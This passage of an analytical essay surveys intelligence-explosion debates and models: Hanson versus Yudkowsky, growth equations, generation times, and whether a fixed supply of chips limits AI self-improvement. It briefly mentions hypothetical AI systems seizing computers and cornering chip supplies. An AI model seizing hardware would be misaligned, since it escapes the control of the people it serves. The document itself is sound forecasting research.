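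If the AI gets 10,000 times as much computing power but works only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement to its code is also worth more because it runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so progress that had almost stalled could start to drive further progress. Yudkowsky noted that any number of owners can use a good design, whereas an AI that has seized computers can defend them against other AIs.

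A local explosion therefore implies that one project buys or seizes a rapidly growing share of the world's chips, while a distributed one implies a market in which many owners with similar software bid against each other for them. Hanson expected the owners of fast digital minds to put them to work on the most valuable projects, including better chips. Hall's AI accountant trades in the same market, selling its labour and buying hardware from a specialist.

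Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, suggested a mixture of the two. The first project to copy human minds could make millions of copies of a few loyal experts, who would act as a cartel and buy up much of the existing hardware in several countries. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since even twins fight. If Shulman was right, though, a huge number of minds could take part in an intelligence explosion while buying chips as a single group.

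How much hardware the leader needs at the start is a separate question. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical older scenario as a small team whose system becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. In that scenario, chips would limit how far the winner could spread but would hardly affect who won. Yudkowsky left the question open in 2013, writing that projects with the smartest researchers have the advantage if better algorithms matter more than hardware, and that those with the most computing power do if hardware matters more.

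### The two cases in 2025 and 2026

The designs have converged, as Hanson predicted. Most leading language models are versions of the transformer, a neural network architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. The models also learn a vast amount of human knowledge from text. But Hanson had admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and had written that "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Developers later succeeded with an approach close to the one he ruled out. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, but he had also rejected neural networks.

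Skills also pass between models more easily than Yudkowsky expected. A developer can put questions to a competitor's model, collect the answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Because the training data was text, nobody had to translate one network's internal concepts into another's.

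Yudkowsky had listed relearning from a shared dataset as a feature of his local extreme, but he didn't foresee that a rival AI would write the dataset. Distillation is good evidence for Hanson's view that followers can copy. However, a follower can't tell from the leading model's answers how the leader trained it, and the follower still needs chips for its own training.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. This too favours Hanson, since no project has left the rest far behind. It is weaker evidence about a future in which progress is much faster. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling about every nine months, a follower six months behind needs about 1.6 times as much compute to match the leader. If it doubled every month, the follower would need 64 times as much.

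Secrecy fits Yudkowsky's local extreme better. Leading companies keep many of their training methods secret, and Anthropic made cuts to METR's assessment to protect that secrecy. Hanson's claim allows for some secrecy, however, because he said only that human projects leak much more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. The followers are only months behind, so either the secrets are leaking or other developers are finding the same methods independently.

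Teams of agents offer some support for both sides. Agora's best method grew out of many earlier contributions, which looks a lot like Hanson's slow accumulation of small improvements and counts against Yudkowsky's low opinion of groups that communicate in words. But a team's agents usually work for one owner, as Asaria and colleagues' agents did, and often run on the same model. This is closer to Shulman's cartel than to a market of independent AIs, and a company could have a local explosion involving thousands of agents.

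Several companies compete to buy and rent chips, and no AI has cornered the supply. The small team with very little compute has not appeared either. Leading developers train their models on enormous numbers of chips, so hardware has mattered from the start.

In 2008, Yudkowsky also described a scenario that he thought unlikely and said would count against him "to some degree". In it, researchers improve an AI fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability, while it already uses so much hardware that adding more doesn't set off an explosion. This describes progress up to 2026 well. He ruled out the possibility that such an AI could pass the level of a very smart human and keep improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings well enough to set off an explosion. Models that write most of their developer's code are beginning to test that prediction.

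## When a loop accelerates and when it fades

Self-improvement within one project or across many can speed up, hold a steady pace or fade. The outcome depends on how much each gain helps produce the next and how long that takes. A few short equations cover most cases.

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency. The simplest equation for a loop ties the speed of improvement to the level that $A$ has already reached:

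$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

The left side is the rate at which $A$ grows, $k$ sets the pace at the start, and the exponent $r$ measures how strongly past gains help with new ones. At $r = 0$ they don't help, and $A$ rises by the same amount every year. At $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$ it rises by more each year, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. At $r = 1$ the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth, like money earning compound interest. When $r$ is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

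Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant proportion, so an endless series of them fits into a finite time and $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes it would happen. The date is still useful, because something the equation leaves out must change the growth before then. A few measures, however, could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between a system's errors becomes infinite once it stops making errors on the tasks in question.

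### When the researchers are software

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress in general, and several recent models of AI research start from it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive each one is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for duplication, since people who work at the same time often pursue the same idea or get in each other's way. If $\lambda = 0.7$, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.62 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage gain from the same amount of research by 29 per cent.

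With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1 - \beta$. This is less than 1, so progress fades unless the number of researchers keeps growing, as it did in chip research.

In a self-improvement loop, better software supplies the extra researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let $C$ be the compute they run on. Their labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, as in the example of the 1,000 chips:

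$$L = C \times A$$

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute stays fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant, and this equation reduces to the first one with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. The loop accelerates when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, when the extra labour from each gain outweighs the extra difficulty.

Take $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that $r = 1.2$. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.62 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. The growth rate therefore rises by 15 per cent. With $\beta = 0.9$ the difficulty multiplies it by 0.54 instead, $r$ is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent. The two loops hardly differ at first, but after ten doublings they are far apart:

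| | $\beta = 0.5$, $r = 1.2$ | $\beta = 0.9$, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 months | 121 months |
| Afterwards | infinite at 46 months | ever slower |

A one-off purchase of chips would speed up either loop, since doubling $C$ makes progress 1.62 times as fast. But it would not change $r$, so a fading loop would still fade, though from a higher speed.

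In the model, the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays constant. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. However, the model assumes that research needs only labour, while real experiments also need chips.

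### Solomonoff's doublings

Computer scientists found the same behaviour decades ago when they considered AI systems that design faster computers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines could do as much research as all human computer scientists combined, the cost would halve every two years.

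Ord reduces this to a simple series. AI systems do the research, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Computing speed would be infinite after four years.

Solomonoff's own version included the money needed to buy machines. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human research community, his equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthened the wait less than fivefold, because falling prices made up for most of the missing money. The model is optimistic because it has no counterpart to $\beta$, so computing never gets harder to improve. Solomonoff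 wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, though he thought at least hundredfold growth was very likely within the 11 years.

Moravec, whose hardware estimates Vinge had used, examined how strong the feedback had to be to produce a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he supposed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to the world's total computing power. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, the result is a singularity, though Moravec had expected tame growth. The square would apply if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

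Moravec narrowed the range four years later. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), $A$ reaches infinity in finite time for any exponent above 1, and lowering the exponent toward 1 only delays this. If $k = 1$ and $A$ starts at 1, $A$ reaches infinity at time 5 with an exponent of 1.2 and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

Moravec also showed, in Ord's account, that Solomonoff's argument doesn't need speeds to double with each generation. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce the next. If the second generation works twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the total time is $2 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots$, which grows without limit. But if speeds rise with the square of the generation number, to 4, 9 and 16 times the first, the total converges to about 3.3 years.

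### The time one generation takes

Ord's paper, from August 2026, makes two corrections to these models. The first concerns growth that is faster than exponential. In the equation with $A^r$ such growth always reaches infinity, but other equations behave differently. Take

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

If $A$ starts at 2, it passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two and a million after three, but it remains finite at all times. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose. Moravec had found a very similar equation in 2003. The correction is minor on its own, because only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential growth and a singularity.

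The second correction matters much more. The equations above assume that every gain feeds back instantly, but an AI system that discovers a better training method doesn't benefit from it until a developer has trained a new model. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time.

Consider a loop with $r = 2$ and $k = 1$ per year. If gains feed back instantly, $A$ starts at 1 and is infinite after one year. Now suppose the developer releases one new model a year, so that $A$ grows by $A^2$ at each release. The values are then

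$$1,\ 2,\ 6,\ 42,\ 1{,}806,\ 3{,}263{,}442$$

After one year $A$ has doubled, and after five it has grown more than three-million-fold. It never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of releases and each adds a finite amount.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th generation, the sum

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

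has to be finite, so generation times must shrink towards zero, and fast enough. The series with halving times meets this condition, and the series $2 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \dots$ does not. Ord proves that only one other condition is necessary, which is that $A$ has no upper limit. Adding a single unit per generation would be enough if the generations got shorter quickly, while no gain per generation, however large, can make up for a fixed generation time.

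Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. In the example with yearly releases, each model improves on the last by a larger factor, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though every generation still takes a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the code around a model can take seconds, while developing a better way to train one takes months and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

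Suppose that each generation makes the system 10 per cent more capable. The first generation takes 60 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, but training and testing always take at least a week. At the initial pace, capability would grow about 1.8-fold a year. After some 21 generations, or about 18 months, the generation time reaches its minimum of a week. Capability then grows exponentially at a constant rate of about 140-fold a year, until the system approaches some upper limit and growth levels off.

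So the acceleration ends once training or test cycles can't get any shorter, even if ideas never get harder to find. But Ord points out that a loop that made research ten times as fast and never accelerated again would still bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

Developers could shorten the cycle by using some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the example of a company that makes training 30 times as efficient. It could train a much larger model in the same time, or train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the last, an unlimited number of runs would fit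 into 20 months. Eth and Davidson accept that efficiency used for speed is not available for capability, so the loop must be strong enough to provide both.

A fixed cycle length limits how fast a gain can multiply. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains grow from one cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months. More researchers or chips can bring a loop closer to that limit but not past it.

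### Adding up the feedback paths

Treating AI labour as compute times efficiency is a convenient simplification, because a more efficient model may also be more capable, and nobody knows exactly how capability turns into research. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived in September 2026 uses elasticities instead of assuming a particular formula. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

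Higher efficiency affects the discovery of further efficiency in at least two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, and higher efficiency also produces more capable AI, which does more research. To find the strength of a path with several steps, one multiplies the elasticities along it. The strengths of all the paths are then added together, and progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as chips or human researchers, if

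$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{research}} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ is the strength of the direct path, $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ is the effect of efficiency on capability, and $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$ is the effect of capability on new discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration.

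The earlier examples are special cases. With $\beta = 0.5$, the direct path has a strength of $1 - \beta = 0.5$. If one per cent more efficiency gives one per cent more AI labour, and that labour speeds up discovery by 0.7 per cent, the second path has a strength of 0.7 and the total is 1.2. If the second path's strength were only 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and progress would fade.

Full automation of research is therefore neither enough for acceleration nor necessary for it. AI systems could do all the research and still produce a total below 1, while a company with human researchers could exceed 1 if its models helped them enough. Other paths, such as using revenue to buy more chips, would raise the total. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for 2026 is below 1.

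Some of the paths may run between companies. Suppose two similar companies each have a ratio of 0.7 in Burtsev's model, so neither could accelerate alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the ratio for the pair is 1.1 and the two accelerate together. If secrecy cut the 0.4 to 0.2, the ratio would fall to 0.9. This gives Hanson's distributed explosion a precise form, and it means that someone who measures only a single company could miss an acceleration across the industry.

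### Growth spurts

Elasticities can change as a loop runs, so a total that is above 1 now may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think is likely to cause what they call growth spurts.

Suppose training requires two processes that at first use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency $A$ follows from adding their compute costs:

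$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Let both start at 2, so that $A = 1$. Doubling $A_2$ raises $A$ to 1.33, and a tenfold improvement raises it to 1.82, but no improvement in $A_2$, however large, can raise $A$ above 2. At the start, a one per cent improvement in the second process raises $A$ by about half a per cent. After the tenfold improvement, it raises $A$ by less than a tenth of a per cent, because the second process now uses only 9 per cent of the compute. The loop stalls unless AI starts to improve the first process as well.

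A component can also reach its own limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves half of the possible performance, it can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes many. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code belongs to the first group. Impressive gains on such tasks could come from a burst of progress that is about to end.

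In Burtsev's model, a spurt can end even when no component has been neglected. As a research approach nears its limits, each gain gets harder, until the ratio falls below 1. A new approach could raise the limits and start another spurt.

### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson asked which side of the threshold software research would be on if AI systems took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They call the accelerating outcome a software intelligence explosion. Their key quantity is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. They call it $r$, but we write $q$ because it is not the exponent in the equations above.

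The two are closely related. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate $g_A$ while research labour grows at $g_L$, the extra labour in Jones's equation exactly offsets the extra difficulty. Hence $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, and

$$q = \frac{g_A}{g_L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Both $q$ and the exponent pass 1 when $\lambda = \beta$. The accelerating example above has $q = 1.4$, and the fading one has $q = 0.78$. Researchers can estimate $q$ before AI does all the work by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort grew.

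Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from the research group Epoch. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate of $q = 4$ for algorithms in general, based on a median efficiency improvement of 28 per cent a year and growth of about 7 per cent a year in computing jobs and degrees in the United States.

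They then raised the range because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and count gains in efficiency but not new abilities. They thought accounting for either omission might double $q$. Their best guess was between 1 and 4.

The data only weakly support such a guess. Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting people who published papers, which leaves out changes in the quality of researchers and any work that companies kept secret. The figure for image recognition also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on a chip depends on the computing power needed to run one. The adjustments for omitted improvements, which together could raise $q$ fourfold, are guesses.

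A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger and more frequent experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of computing, an opportunity they would not have with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the compute to use them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that $q$ is above 1, and argued that targeted experiments would settle more than further analysis of the same data.

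Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range, however good, can prove that a singularity is coming or rule one out, because growth could strengthen or weaken later. For example, if capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, many models would imply a singularity, but the growth rate could also keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without capability becoming infinite.

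The estimates are more useful for predicting speed over a year or two. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. With $q = 3$, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With $q = 0.7$, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They thought this was roughly as fast as AI was already improving in 2025 from software and hardware together. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

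To allow for a fixed supply of chips, Eth and Davidson lowered their range for $q$ to between 0.5 and 2. Nearly all of the original range implied acceleration, but the lower one allows the loop to either accelerate or fade. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if people don't step in to prevent it. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of past software progress came from having more chips each year.

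## Whether a fixed stock of chips stops the loop

Researchers rarely know whether a change to a training method will help until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much AI progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on it. If the AIs had to share the chips that a thousand people use today, most would have no chips to test their ideas on, and together they might achieve little more than the thousand people do.

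Careful planning would get more out of the chips, but only up to a point, and ideas would keep getting harder to find. Forethought, the research group that published Eth and Davidson's report, also published *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper calls the chip shortage the best objection to such an explosion, but concludes that there is a good chance it would matter only in the late stages.

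### How well labour can replace chips

The strength of the objection depends on how far researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If researchers' pay rises by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a company will use $\sigma$ per cent more compute per researcher.

Let $L$ be research labour and $E$ experimental compute, both measured so that today's amount is 1. The usual formula for the research effort $R$ that they produce together is

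$$R = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. At $\sigma = 1$ the exponents break down, and the formula becomes $R = E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

Give the two inputs equal weight, keep the chips at $E = 1$, and let better software multiply the labour. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula simplifies to $R = 2L/(1+L)$, which never reaches 2, so unlimited labour can at most double research effort. At $\sigma = 1$ research effort is the square root of labour, and a hundredfold rise in labour gives ten times the output. Above 1 there is no ceiling either, and extra labour adds more:

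| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

Going from a thousand researchers to a million, with the same chips, therefore multiplies research effort by anything from 2 to 266.

Any $\sigma$ below 1 limits how much AI software progress can speed up. With equal weights, the limit is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times the present speed. One estimate of $\sigma$ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and Forethought calculates that this would limit progress to about 6 times its present speed. The limit rises steeply as $\sigma$ approaches 1, to 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91. Chips could therefore be a bottleneck and still allow a great deal of acceleration before progress reaches the limit.

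Replacing labour with $R$ in Jones's equation changes the condition for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the three cases. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the loop accelerates when $\lambda > \beta$, as before. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, it accelerates when $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$, which is harder to satisfy. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

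Even the middle case, with equal weights, weakens the loop by halving $q$, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research. Eth and Davidson made a cut of that size. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute nearer two thirds, based on their guess at how AI companies divide research spending between chips and people, so they would cut $q$ to a third. Their central estimates of $q$ for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Cutting those to a third gives values between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the loop fades.

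### The same data, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by using far more research compute per employee, compute and researchers should be good substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu treated raw compute as the input, they got $\sigma = 2.58$, which implies no bottleneck.

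They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, where each experiment is a fixed fraction of the size of the company's largest training runs. If a useful test has to be a thousandth of the size of the final run, it takes ten times as much compute once the final run is ten times as large. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which probably means they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gave $\sigma = -0.10$. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

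The two answers differ only because Whitfill and Wu made different assumptions in each about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small tests remain informative as models grow, the first answer is closer to the truth, and a million AI researchers could achieve a great deal. If tests have to grow in proportion to the models, those researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

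Both estimates are weak, since they rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the second estimate comes entirely from how staff numbers moved with pay and chip prices. The first estimate has problems too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

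### Chips to run the researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and this can limit the loop even if experiments use no compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Research requires all of these tasks, and more work on one only partly makes up for too little on another.

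Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, and its chips can do the work of another 300. While AI can do only half the tasks, the people have to cover the other half, which limits the pace of research. As AI learns more tasks, the people can concentrate on fewer. Once AI can do three quarters of them, every task gets the same attention, and the company has the equivalent of 400 researchers. Automating more tasks after that adds nothing, because the chips still do the work of only 300 researchers and the people would have to help with tasks that AI can already do. If efficiency doubled, the same chips would do the work of 600, for a total of 700, provided AI could do at least six sevenths of the tasks.

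A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, much like $q$, and both have to exceed 1. His central estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

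Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the range of published estimates. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

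His result is sensitive to how he measured that rate. The measure closest to the model's input is the yearly fall in inference compute required for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. It implies that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year, which would raise the return from 1.07 to 1.36. Tadepalli combined this figure with three estimates from model training, which lowered it, partly because it came from a small set of open models over a short period. He also leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of that compute would make acceleration harder than his simulations suggest.

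### Gains that depend on scale

Past growth in algorithmic efficiency may have depended on having more chips each year. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one innovation at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Others they took from the literature gave less than another tenfold, so at small scale they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

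Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold reduction, and its benefits also depend on scale. Measured logarithmically, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress that they could account for.

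The extrapolation is long, because the largest model tested had 29 million parameters. Small errors in the estimate of how fast LSTMs improve with size would change the multipliers considerably. But the direct comparisons already show the transformer's advantage growing with scale.

If this pattern continues, a chip shortage would weaken the loop by making new algorithms both less useful to developers and harder to find. An idea that helps only in large models may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test, and researchers without the compute for a large test could discard it.

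Cunningham and colleagues summarise the Gundlach group's results as gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the slower pace is the better guide to research with fixed chips, estimates of $q$ based on frontier progress should fall by more than half. That may be too pessimistic, because a company whose chip supply stopped growing could still train at today's large scale and keep using algorithms that work well at that size. It would lose only the extra gains that larger runs would have brought.

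Past progress might also have favoured large models because developers knew they would soon have more compute and looked for algorithms that would use it well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply might look for different algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are.

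### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers could run smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates that developers could still have produced half of them with only eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or with only as much compute as was used to train GPT-2. This is good evidence that much useful research needs few chips. But Barnett counts every innovation equally, and the Gundlach group found that a couple of changes account for most of the gains, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress.

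Researchers could also choose experiments better. Avoiding failed experiments would bring a modest gain, but learning more from each one could bring a much larger gain.

Today's agents have plenty of room to make better use of the chips they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents had six days to answer a research question. In both, the agents left some of their compute unused, and expert reviewers complained mainly about poor judgement, including the choice of experiments, rather than about how many were run. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent faster chips for eight research topics, and an AI reviewer's score for its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

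*AIRA_2* (2026) found the opposite on a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. Its agents improved consistently with more compute, and eight chips let them run about eight times as many experiments. The results probably differ because agents can use a benchmark score to see which attempts worked. On open-ended questions, poor judgement currently limits agents more than a shortage of chips does, so better agents could speed up research considerably with the hardware companies already own. But as their judgement improves, they are likely to run into the limits of that hardware.

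Some improvements need no large training run. Developers can rewrite the harness around a finished model, or speed up its code and check the result in minutes. Forethought argues that AI needs only one good route to further progress, so a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop only if every route required big experiments. But these routes may bring only a temporary burst of progress.

The most important reply is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper too. If a new method trains a model to the same level with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that level. Efficiency $A$ then multiplies both inputs. The formula for research effort has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output, so

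$$R(AE, AL) = A \times R(E, L)$$

whatever the value of $\sigma$. Neither input holds back the other, and the condition for acceleration is again $\lambda > \beta$, even on a fixed stock of chips. This requires efficiency to rise equally fast for experiments and for running AI researchers, and it may not, because most experiments involve training while the researchers use inference.

A sceptic could reply that companies will use the new method to train a more capable model on the same chips. If experiments have to keep pace with the best model's capability, each one will take as much compute as before, so companies won't be able to run more of them. Forethought answers that over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This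 is a good argument against the extreme case in which extra researchers add nothing, but it is weaker for any one company, which could have kept up its own number of large experiments by buying chips faster than the rest of the world.

Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought's best guess for $\sigma$, based mostly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, is between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, this allows at least a 32-fold acceleration. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

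### An experiment to measure it

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. Company records can't replace such a trial, since the best teams may also get the most chips. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, and suggest using AI agents in place of people to save money. Companies could more cheaply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

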